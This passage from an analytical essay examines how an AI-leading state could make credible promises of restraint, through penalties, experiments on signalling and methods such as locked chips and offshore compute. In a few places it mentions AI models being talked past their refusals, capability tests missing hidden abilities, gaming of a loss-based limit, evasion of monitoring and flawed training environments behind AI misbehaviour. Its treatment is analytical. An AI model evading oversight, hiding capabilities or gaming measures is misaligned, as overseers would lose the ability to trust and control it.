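Voters may not want to impose audience costs. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Yoder similarly argues that hawkish publics tend to punish concessions more than shows of strength, and notes that survey experiments have found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, or none at all. If voters welcomed the breach, their approval would give the leader another reason to break the promise.

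The public can also punish a leader for making a promise at all. According to Fuerst, President Nasser did little to reassure Israel in the years before it attacked Egypt in 1956, partly because he thought an attack unlikely and partly because he feared for his standing in Egypt and the Arab world. Voters also punish individual leaders rather than the state, and Yoder cites Fearon's observation that promises about the distant future are tied less directly to the leader who makes them than promises made in a crisis. A president who expects to leave office before the country becomes dominant has little to lose if a successor breaks the promise.

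Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more say over any first strike, so that a president who ignored it would face greater political consequences. The effect would depend on which actions the law covered. A 2014 bill that never became law would have required consultation with Congress before a significant armed conflict, defined as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so a similar law might not cover it. For covert action, a president can already limit notice to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, so most legislators might learn of a breach only after it had succeeded, too late to deter it.

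Allies might punish a leader that broke its word to a third country, since they depend on its word too. Yoder thinks this works only if the allies matter to the leader, could plausibly leave the alliance and object to what it did. Allies that fear the same rival may not object. As the leader pulls further ahead, its allies may depend on it more for their security, which makes their threats to leave less believable.

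In the repeated game, a trade embargo is part of L. Suppose a leader relies on imported chips and machinery and would lose 2 a year under an embargo. If it later learns to make these things itself and the loss falls to 0.5, an embargo deters it only a quarter as much. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how the leading AI country might come to control more than 99% of world output. If that happened, the other countries would have very little to withhold.

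Davidson also notes in the essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, that a country could gain a decisive advantage in this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A penalty for aggression would not apply to such a country, because it would have broken no promise. A rival that fears being outgrown would therefore need a different commitment from one that fears being attacked.

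Davidson's scenario sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that even a small country could do so with a large enough head start, provided that the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. That suggests trade penalties may bind early, while the leader still needs foreign goods, but weaken later, in the period that worries the rival.

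### A larger prize in the two-year example

The two-year example shows how quickly the required penalty can grow. When each year's prize was worth 1, a penalty of 0.1 was enough to make the rising state's promise credible.

Suppose that AI makes next year's prize worth 10, while the declining state's odds of winning a war still fall from 0.6 to 0.1 and fighting still costs it 0.1. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.1 = 6.5 to the declining state. To prevent an attack, the rising state can give it all of this year's prize, worth 1, but must also promise it 5.5 next year. By next year, the declining state could get only 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9 by fighting. The rising state could therefore keep 4.6 of what it promised and hand over only 0.9, so only a penalty of at least 4.6 will stop it from breaking its promise.

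Removing capability also becomes harder. The declining state must be able to get 5.5 by fighting next year, so its chance of winning must be at least 0.56, up from 0.2.

| Next year's prize | Penalty needed | Odds the declining state must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 49.6 | 0.596 |

The required penalty keeps growing with the prize and approaches half of it. The required odds approach 0.6, the same as this year's, and never need to go higher. So the most that removal can require is that power does not shift at all. This is very demanding, since the rising state would give up nearly all of the military advantage it expected from AI, but the target is fixed, whereas the size of the penalty depends on what the technology turns out to be worth.

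A penalty that grew with the prize would avoid this problem, but there is no particular reason to expect voters' anger or lost trade to grow that way. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets with a third party and add to them as its economy grew. The rising state would have a reason to agree to either solution, because it would end up with 4.5, compared with 0.4 × 11 − 0.1 = 4.3 from war, assuming that it too would lose 0.1 by fighting.

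### Why a smaller penalty might be enough

In the game, penalties seem useless unless they cover the whole prize, partly because every aggressive leader has the same V_D. A real rival would be unsure how much the leader wanted domination. Suppose the rival thinks the leader has a 30% chance of being aggressive, and that an aggressive leader is equally likely to value domination at anything from 0 to 20. With no penalty, the risk is 30%, which exceeds the rival's limit of 20%, so it attacks. A penalty of 8 would restrain the 40% of possible aggressive leaders who value domination at less than 8. The risk then falls to 18%, and the rival waits.

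Doubts about the technology help in the same way. If the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance the leader will gain a decisive advantage, it can accept a 40% chance that the leader would use it. This is the main reason Patell and Guest think restraint may be feasible. It seems a good reason, because no government today can be sure such an advantage is possible.

Uncertainty can also work against the leader. In Fuerst's model, a declining state that knows how strong its rival will become attacks only if the rival is certain to become much stronger. When it doesn't know, it may also attack a rival that only might become much stronger. Uncertainty therefore helps a leader that others have good reason to fear, but hurts a harmless one that can't prove it is harmless.

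In a more hopeful result, Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty* finds that both sides have more reason to behave honestly when neither knows what the other would count as cooperation. This may help with disputes over trade or influence. It is less relevant to survival, because a leading state can hardly doubt that its rival wants to survive.

Rivals also have options between doing nothing and going to war. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, found that a declining state could use limited containment to reduce a rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals. A hostile state has less to gain by pretending if it will meet some opposition however well it behaves. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder model a declining state that can also choose from a range of limited responses. In the model, having these options prevents war and lets the rising state show its intentions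 by making fewer demands. Schram and Yoder say this contradicts the view that states often start preventive wars against harmless rivals by mistake. Against an AI programme, limited responses could include export controls or minor sabotage. These would help only if they slowed the leader down, and a sudden jump in capability might leave no time for that.

Domination might also be worth less than rivals fear. V_D is only what the leader would gain beyond what it could have in peace. If ruling over everyone else is worth 10 and being the richest country in a peaceful world is worth 8, then V_D is 2, and a modest penalty would outweigh it. Patell and Guest observe that the United States could use powerful AI to out-innovate its adversaries, and that it would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead. The same growth that made an embargo harmless could thus make conquest less attractive. Patell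 and Guest still think the loss from choosing tyranny is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own. However, a leader may want domination more for safety than for profit. If it fears what its rival will do after catching up, the penalty has to outweigh that fear as well as V_D.

Finally, the promise may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries may expect to catch up, or to find strengths outside AI. In the repeated game, suppose that others can impose a loss of only 0.5 a year for the first five years after a breach, and 2 a year from then on. With d = 0.9, the leader's future losses total about 12.5, enough to deter a breach that gains it 10. If its lead were permanent, they would total only 4.5. The prospect of others catching up deters a breach only if the leader can't use the first five years to stop them, and a decisive strategic advantage,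 as Patell and Guest define it, would let it do so.

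## What do experiments show about whether promises from powerful states are believed?

In theory, a promise of restraint becomes harder to believe as the state that makes it grows stronger. Researchers have tested whether people react this way, using surveys about imaginary crises or games in which players bargain for money. Most of these studies measured only whether people believe a promise or a threat, which does not show whether a state would keep its promise. A rival might trust a state that later breaks its word, or attack one that would have kept it.

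### Strength and past behaviour

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 American adults to imagine advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations after the dispute. Some respondents read that American forces were stronger in the region, and others read that Chinese forces were. Some read that China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam over other islands, while the rest read that it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

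Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge the American military presence even if the United States gave way. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean more trust, Chinese superiority lowered trust by 0.18 points and a good record raised it by 0.34. Adjusting for respondents' characteristics changes these figures to 0.21 and 0.35. The record therefore mattered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as strength. Both effects are small, since strength explains less than 1% of the variation in answers and the record about 2%.

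A good record helped a strong China by 0.42 points and a weak China by 0.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These estimates don't support the idea that a reputation loses its value as a state pulls ahead, since the gain should then have been smaller for a strong China. But the test was weak, because the scenario gave China an advantage in only one region and left it open to retaliation.

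Strength still made respondents more willing to concede to China. It made China's threat more believable by 0.40 points, about twice as much as it made the assurance less believable. Cebul and colleagues point out that the overall effect could reverse for a state whose threats everyone already believes, because more power would add little to its threats while still undermining its assurances. A state with a large lead in AI might be in that position.

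Governments may not think like the general public, so as a rough check, Cebul and colleagues looked separately at the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. Both effects on trust were larger in this group (0.27 for strength and 0.49 for the record), though with so few people the effect of strength narrowly missed statistical significance.

China's bad record in this experiment included both going back on a deal and behaving aggressively. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) separated the two in a survey of 1,515 American adults. All of them read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and some also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace. That information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16. People seem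 to trust a country less for breaking its word as well as for arming, but they are more forgiving of an ally.

The broken commitment had no clear effect on whether respondents wanted to work with either government. If officials react the same way, other countries might trust a leader less after a breach but keep dealing with the leader's country much as before, which would be a weak penalty. Evidence about voters at home is mixed. Takei cites two experiments in which voters punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace, and an attempt to replicate one of them, which found no such effect.

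### Which costs make people believe a signal?

Quek tested the four types of signalling cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person also read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings.

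| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: X has already paid | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: X pays only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment: X pays over time, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: X has paid, and recovers the cost if it follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat more believable than no cost did, although for instalment costs the difference could be due to chance. A low cost helped only if X could get it back by following through. The average ratings also depend on wording. They range from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four cases in the first column, even though X bears no cost in any of them. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for every type except the reducible one, so comparing figures along a row is safer than comparing them down a column.

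These experiments tested threats, and nobody has shown that promises of restraint work the same way. If they do, a token penalty would not reassure anyone, but even a modest deposit that a state gets back by behaving well might. The result for sunk costs is the least likely to carry over to promises, since an aggressive AI leader would give up more than a restrained one to be trusted.

Some evidence suggests that politicians read signals much as the public does. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how resolved the members thought a state was, as they did for the public. Members varied considerably in how far they believed the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political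 experience. A commitment that convinces one government might therefore fail to convince its successor, even if the commitment hasn't changed.

For a penalty at home to reassure a rival, the rival must know about it. In *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment on 1,404 Americans, respondents recognised that a foreign leader who made a threat would face a domestic penalty for backing down. They expected the penalty to be about as large in a dictatorship as in a democracy. This is mildly encouraging for governments that hope to bind themselves, but the experiment again tested threats rather than promises.

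Most of these surveys asked Americans to judge other countries, whereas the question for AI is often how much other countries would trust the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* summarises work by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that political polarisation among Americans lowers foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power. They studied whether people think the country is reliable rather than whether they expect it to show restraint, but a rival that worries about what the next president will do has a similar reason for doubt.

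### Mistrust between peaceful players

Reassurance can fail even when two sides are equally powerful and neither is gaining on the other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the theory that peaceful states can identify each other by taking risks that hostile states would avoid. They had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round game for money in random pairs. Benign players earned most if both cooperated, while hostile players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes, so cooperating early could serve as a signal.

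The theory predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and odds that the experiment used. They did so at most 54% of the time, even when each player had a two-in-three chance of being benign. Early cooperation did carry information, since fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated first were benign at the lowest stakes and almost 85% were at the highest. But many benign players were too pessimistic to use it. Those who refused to cooperate at first, when cooperating would have benefited them, later guessed their partner's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. A leading state could therefore send an honest and costly signal and still fail to reassure a suspicious rival.

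### Bargaining while power shifts

Other laboratory games are more like the AI case because one player grows stronger as the game goes on. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) reports an experiment in which the rising player's chance of winning a fight went from 30% to 70% after the first round. The declining player could accept an offer or force a fight immediately. The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round for one group of 36 participants, and a 70% chance for another group of 36. Once participants had some experience, declining players rejected 51% of first offers in the 30% group and 63% in the 70% group. That difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08), but it was clearer among offers of at least half the prize, where the rejection rates were 45% and 61%.

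Declining players thus seem to fear a shift in power more when they expect to live with it for longer. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015), the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, also giving players private information made no significant difference.

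Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, also tested remedies. Students in Nanjing played a game with two prizes of 10 tokens each. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. As in the two-year example, this player did slightly better by attacking at once than by accepting the whole first prize and nothing afterwards (11 tokens on average, compared with 10). The rising player announced what it planned to offer in the second stage.

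When the rising player was free to change that plan, the declining player attacked 56.6% of the time, and the plan had no detectable effect on its decision. Declining players were right to discount the plan, because rising players who reached the second stage offered only 0.47 tokens on average. When a computer carried out the announced plan, so the rising player could not change it, the attack rate fell to 44.3%.

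In theory, the binding plan should have ended war altogether. One reason it didn't is that rising players often offered too little. In 42% of cases they committed themselves to less than 11 tokens in total, and about 60% of those offers led to an attack. Offers of 11 or more were adequate and impossible to break, but 32% of them still led to an attack, perhaps because some players disliked an unequal division.

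Attacks also fell, to 41.0%, when the declining player started with a 70% chance of winning instead of 80%, which made the shift in power smaller. Raising the cost of a fight from 5 tokens to 9 for each player had a stronger effect. The declining player then almost never attacked if it had received a large enough first offer. This supports the view that nuclear weapons make a preventive attack on an AI programme unlikely.

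Attacks also became less common when players could exchange messages or kept the same partner for all 20 rounds. But the declining player was strong again at the start of each round, so it could punish a partner that had cheated it in the previous round. A rival of a permanently dominant state would have no later chance to punish a broken promise.

### Comparing removal with a penalty

No published experiment appears to compare a removed option with a penalised one. In the game run by Abbink and colleagues, the computer removed the rising player's option of changing its offer, but no group could change the offer and pay a fine. The earlier experiments on side payments did not test penalties either, since the payments were either binding or not binding at all. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) studied players who could give up some of their own freedom of choice,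 but they used this to win concessions, not to reassure anyone.

The two-year example could serve as the basis for a direct test. All rising players would make the same promise about next year's prize, under one of four rules:

- they can break the promise freely;
- they pay a fixed fine for breaking it;
- a computer carries it out;
- they give up enough future strength for the rival to enforce it by fighting.

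Next year's prize would be worth either 1 or 10. A fine of 0.2 is more than the 0.1 the rising player gains by breaking the promise when the prize is 1, but far less than the 4.6 gained when it is 10. If the theory is right, the fine will prevent attacks only when the prize is small, while the last two rules will prevent them in both cases. Another group could face a fine of 5 with the larger prize. If declining players attacked more often in that group than when the computer enforced the promise, people would trust removal more than an equally effective penalty.

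The experimenters would measure belief by asking declining players what they expected to receive next year. To measure promise-keeping, they would have every rising player choose next year's offer before learning whether the rival had attacked. Otherwise they would see only whether players kept the promises that rivals had trusted. In another version, rising players could secretly or openly rebuild the strength they had given up.

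Such an experiment would still provide little evidence about overwhelming power. In the games run by Tingley and by Abbink and colleagues, the rising player ended up with a 70% chance of winning, so its rival was weaker but not helpless. An experimenter could raise that figure to 99%, but the loser would still lose only a few dollars, and the players would know the rules for certain. A government that feared for its survival would have to decide whether a rival had really given up a capability, and might be much less willing to take the risk. Experiments in which students keep nearly all of a ten-token prize also can't show what a government would do if it could dominate the world without being punished.

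## How could a state give up AI capability, and what would each method take away?

To give up AI capability, a government has to give up particular things, such as chips, AI models or weapons, and its rivals have to be able to tell that it no longer has them. This is harder than in a laboratory game, where an experimenter can remove a player's option by changing a line of code. A government could keep computing power abroad, lock it, build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or build weapons that can fire only in defence. All four methods are still proposals. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic ones today, and far from obvious that it should.

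### Compute held abroad

A leading state could deposit money in escrow with a third party. But the third party would eventually have to return the money, and an aggressive leader could wait until then. Setting the repayment date some years after the leader reached a certain level of AI capability would give rivals time to catch up or to negotiate a new international order, but the leader would still lose this reason for restraint once it was repaid.

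Chips avoid this problem because a state can use them without keeping them on its own territory. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over, and train and run its models on them remotely. The host would never need to return the chips, and could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise.

Patell and Guest class this as a reducible cost, with the chips as the deposit. In their model, the leader also loses its deposit if the rival attacks first, so a real agreement would need to specify whether the host should cut off a leader that was attacked.

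Once the host cuts off the leader's compute abroad, the leader also loses capability. If the leader has k times as much compute as its rival and keeps a share s of its own abroad, the cut-off leaves it with k(1 − s) times as much as the rival. The two are then level only if s = 1 − 1/k. A leader with twice its rival's compute would have to keep half of its own abroad, and one with ten times as much would have to keep 90% abroad.

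The host also has to cut off access to the chips early enough, because an attacker may need them most while it is developing a weapon. If the leader has already used them to design a missile defence, the host can't take back the design, and the leader may have copied its best models to computers at home. A host that waited for the attack might punish the leader heavily without stopping the attack.

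American companies already run AI data centres in other countries, and agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 could put some of the most advanced ones in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions, which would be hard to undo because moving the facilities is expensive. A state that wanted to bind itself would want the host to have this leverage, but it would also have to accept the other risks that Brookings describes. The host's laws may allow it to demand data or interfere with operations, and spies may find it easier to steal model weights. The state could also lose capability without breaking any promise if someone else destroyed the chips. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in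 the Middle East.

Choosing the host would be difficult. A country that relies on the leader for its defence may be afraid to cut it off, while one friendly to the rival may be too eager to do so. The method itself is simple, since disabling the cooling system, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline.

A rival could send inspectors to count the chips abroad, but it would also need to know how many the leader had at home. Suppose the leader declares ten units of compute and keeps nine abroad. If it secretly builds another four at home, every declared chip is still where it should be, but a cut-off leaves the leader with five units instead of one.

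The leader could also take its chips back by force, using the same military strength it was using against its rival. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which Patell and Guest think would be harder than striking the rival alone. The choice of hardware could also help a little, since Brookings notes that some data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are small enough to smuggle, while others, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, are much harder to steal. Still, a leader that could disarm a nuclear power by hacking might also disable the host's off switch.

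### Locked compute

The leader could keep its chips at home if the chips themselves blocked forbidden work. *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips sealed in tamper-resistant enclosures with an extra processor that monitors what each chip computes. States could use such chips in two ways. Under a verify-only agreement, owners could run whatever they liked, but other states could ask for proof that the owners had followed agreed rules and retaliate if they didn't get it. Under an enforced agreement, the chips would block any computation that broke the rules. They might, for example, stop a large training run unless the model had passed certain safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had cryptographically signed them.

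A verify-only agreement is therefore an incentive-changing commitment, while an enforced agreement removes capability.

Aarne and Petrie argue that verify-only agreements are more exposed to a sudden breach than enforced ones. Under a verify-only agreement, each state still owns a large stock of unrestricted chips and can immediately use them all for forbidden work if it walks out. Every other state can do the same, which could start a very fast and dangerous race. Under an enforced agreement, a state's chips stay locked after it walks out. It would have to manufacture new ones without locks, which would give others time to react, especially as no country can currently make the most advanced AI chips alone.

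Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that a verify-only agreement would probably be more stable, because locks also restrain the victims of a breach. Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw in the locks and frees its own chips. Its rivals may notice, but their chips are still locked, and it may take them a long time to find a way round. Without locks, they could have responded at once. The cheater might even be able to disable its rivals' chips. Under one design, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and a chip stops working unless its owner installs a new set that every major state has signed. A state that had freed its own chips could simply refuse to sign. (Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signatories extend the old rules.)

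They support this conclusion with a small model of two states in an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If either breaks it, both race for dominance. Winning is worth W, losing is worth nothing, and there is a chance h that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is also worth nothing. Let p be the chance that the state that broke the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as

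W × (1 − h) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie think 1.5 is a reasonable value for W and 10% for h. With those values, the agreement is stable if p is below 0.74. If rivals can respond immediately, p stays close to one half, and breaking the agreement is worth only about 0.7. If a hidden flaw in the locks raised p to 0.9, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would fail. This limit on p depends heavily on W, and falls to 0.56 if winning is worth 2.

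A state that is already far ahead has a higher chance of winning, p. If W is 1.5 and p is 80%, the leader would join only if it thought a race had more than a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise, its rivals would have to offer it something more.

Enforcement might be more stable if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, by breaking the rules very briefly. With almost real-time monitoring, the state would have to finish within hours, which Aarne and Petrie don't find plausible at present. Locks protect a rival better against a sudden violation, but a rival that worries about a secret flaw in the locks would do better to keep its own chips unrestricted.

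The states would also have to decide what to forbid. Defenders and attackers both search computer systems for weaknesses, and a chip can't reliably distinguish between the two uses. The rules would probably have to limit something cruder, such as the total computation in a training run, which would also block a lot of harmless work.

Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to prefer a "sovereignty guarantee", which would let it keep advancing as long as it did not threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals may prefer a "balance of power guarantee", which would stop the leader from getting too far ahead, because under a sovereignty guarantee the rivals might be far weaker by the time someone invented a threatening technology that the agreement's drafters had not foreseen.

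Rivals would check the locks by inspecting chips. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised chips into the supply and inspectors thoroughly tested one chip in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one compromised chip. With 3,000, the chance would be 95%. It might be easier to cheat by reporting chips as lost and moving them to a hidden data centre, or by building chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a register of chips, chip factories and data centres, with random inspections of each. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites and for sudden changes in the behaviour of a rival's AI researchers. They acknowledge that it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre existed, but think the amount of compute unaccounted for could be fairly small.

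The technology is not ready. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take several years to develop.

### Forgone capabilities

A state could leave its chips unrestricted and limit its AI systems instead, so that they either lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. In principle, this method takes away the least, since the state would keep all the other benefits of AI. Patell and Guest see four difficulties with it.

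**Steering behaviour.** Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product as AI systems become more capable in general, so developers would have to find and suppress them, not just avoid adding them. Making a capable system refuse dangerous requests is also an unsolved problem, and users have often got models to do things their developers tried to prevent. A government has far more time and expertise for this than an ordinary user, and it may also hold the model's weights.

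A rival would have to establish that the leader's model can't do something. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Aarne and Petrie think testers could question a model without seeing its technical details, which would protect the leader's secrets. But the testers would also need to know that the leader was using the same model and had not altered it since the test.

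The leader might also have secret models. Outsiders could check that each publicly available model came from a declared training run, but they couldn't do this for a model that a government keeps to itself. Patell and Guest say a rival might need to track large amounts of compute inside the leader's territory to rule out secret models. Forgoing capabilities would then require much the same register of chips as locking compute.

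**Dual-use research.** Even a limited AI system might do research that leads to new weapons. States can ban some of these technologies by name, such as advanced missile defences. Aarne and Petrie believe a rival would have to monitor all of the leader's research to catch those that nobody has thought of yet. They say this may be less impossible than it sounds if AI systems running on monitored chips eventually do most research, though it would still be very intrusive. The leader could also stop its systems from doing any research with possible military uses, but it would lose a great deal of useful science.

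**Successor systems.** Patell and Guest suggest that each limited system could refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. But if each generation had a 95% chance of passing the limits on intact, the chance of them surviving ten generations would be only about 60%.

Limits that survive every later change would make it harder for developers to alter an AI system's goals, which they may need to do to prevent accidents. Someone could also use the same technique to make malicious principles permanent.

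### Defining the capability to be given up

An agreement to forgo capabilities must also define capability in a way that both sides can measure. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic discussed this problem in late 2026 while debating limits that AI companies might adopt to keep AI under human control. States that wanted to reassure each other would need a similar measure.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies share a measure called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large collection of text. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the small piece of text that comes next. The average of −log(probability) is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and lower values are better. Assuming natural logarithms,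 a model with a loss of 0.99 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 options for a loss of 0.76.

Small differences in loss correspond to large changes in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

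Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a certain milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

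Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A limit on compute alone would miss that progress, but measuring perplexity would capture some of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes this argument and considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability. The Japanese site oaoage lists the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

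| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. His final objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

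Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among models with the same perplexity, capability grew 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

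Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would cover more of what matters, but states would have more to define, test and argue about. Even a good measure of general ability might not show whether a model could find submarines.

A rival government would also have little reason to trust the numbers. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays names an outside verifier, while Kaplan raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside the companies. For an agreement between states, both sides would probably need to trust the evaluators and use the same test text, which they would have to keep out of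 the models' training data.

### Weapons that can fire only in defence

The leader might also limit its weapons by building active shields, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. These are weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. For example, a shield might fire only after its sensors detect an enemy attack. The leader could no longer strike first with these weapons but could still defend itself with them, so it would be less exposed to other countries than if it gave up the weapons altogether.

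The locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent. They show that a weapon can be locked securely, but they restrain individual officers, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the government that built it. A rival would need to know that the leader could not remove the constraints and was not building unconstrained replacements. Active shields would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, since the leader could otherwise attack with the rest.

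Both sides would have reasons to deceive the sensors. The leader could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Hiding an attack might only require jamming a signal, while faking one might require forging a secure message. If so, the leader would be more likely to be left defenceless than to unlock its weapons for a first strike. But Patell and Guest note that sensors such as radar may be easier to fool with a fake attack. Each side might also argue for a trigger that it secretly knew how to manipulate.

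A simpler constraint would be easier to agree on. For example, a missile could disable itself whenever it entered a rival's airspace, which would only require it to track its own location. But it would then be useless for retaliating against that rival.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a version in which an AI system controls a drone and refuses to take part in offensive actions. They call it one of their most speculative ideas. It is unclear, for example, whether destroying missile launchers on enemy territory would count as defence. The owner might also replace the drone's chip with an unrestricted one if war broke out.

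A more serious problem is that purely defensive weapons can help an attacker. A perfect missile defence would fire only at incoming missiles, so it would qualify as an active shield. But its owner could then attack by other means without fear of nuclear retaliation. Active shields would therefore reassure a rival only if the leader also limited its missile defences or gave up most of its other means of attack. Patell and Guest point out that the guarantee needn't be complete, because a rival has less to fear if a first strike would probably fail.

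### The four methods compared

The table assumes that each method works as its supporters intend.

| Method | What the leader loses | Who controls it | How a rival checks | How the leader could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held abroad | Nothing at first, then the chips abroad if the host acts | The host country | Counts chips abroad and searches for undeclared chips at home | Build more at home, copy models home, or seize the chips by force |
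| Locked compute | The computations that the rules forbid | The states that must sign any change to the rules | Tests random chips and inspects factories and data centres | Find a flaw in the locks, hide chips or make unlocked ones |
| Forgone capabilities | Dangerous abilities, and probably some useful research | The leader, unless others hold the weights or control the chips | Tests known models and looks for secret ones | Retrain a model, build a successor without limits, or manipulate the agreed measure |
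| Active shields | The ability to strike first with those weapons | The weapon's built-in constraints, which the leader must be unable to change | Inspects the weapons and the rest of the arsenal | Fake an attack, remove the constraints or use other weapons |

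## How quickly could a capability that was given up be regained?

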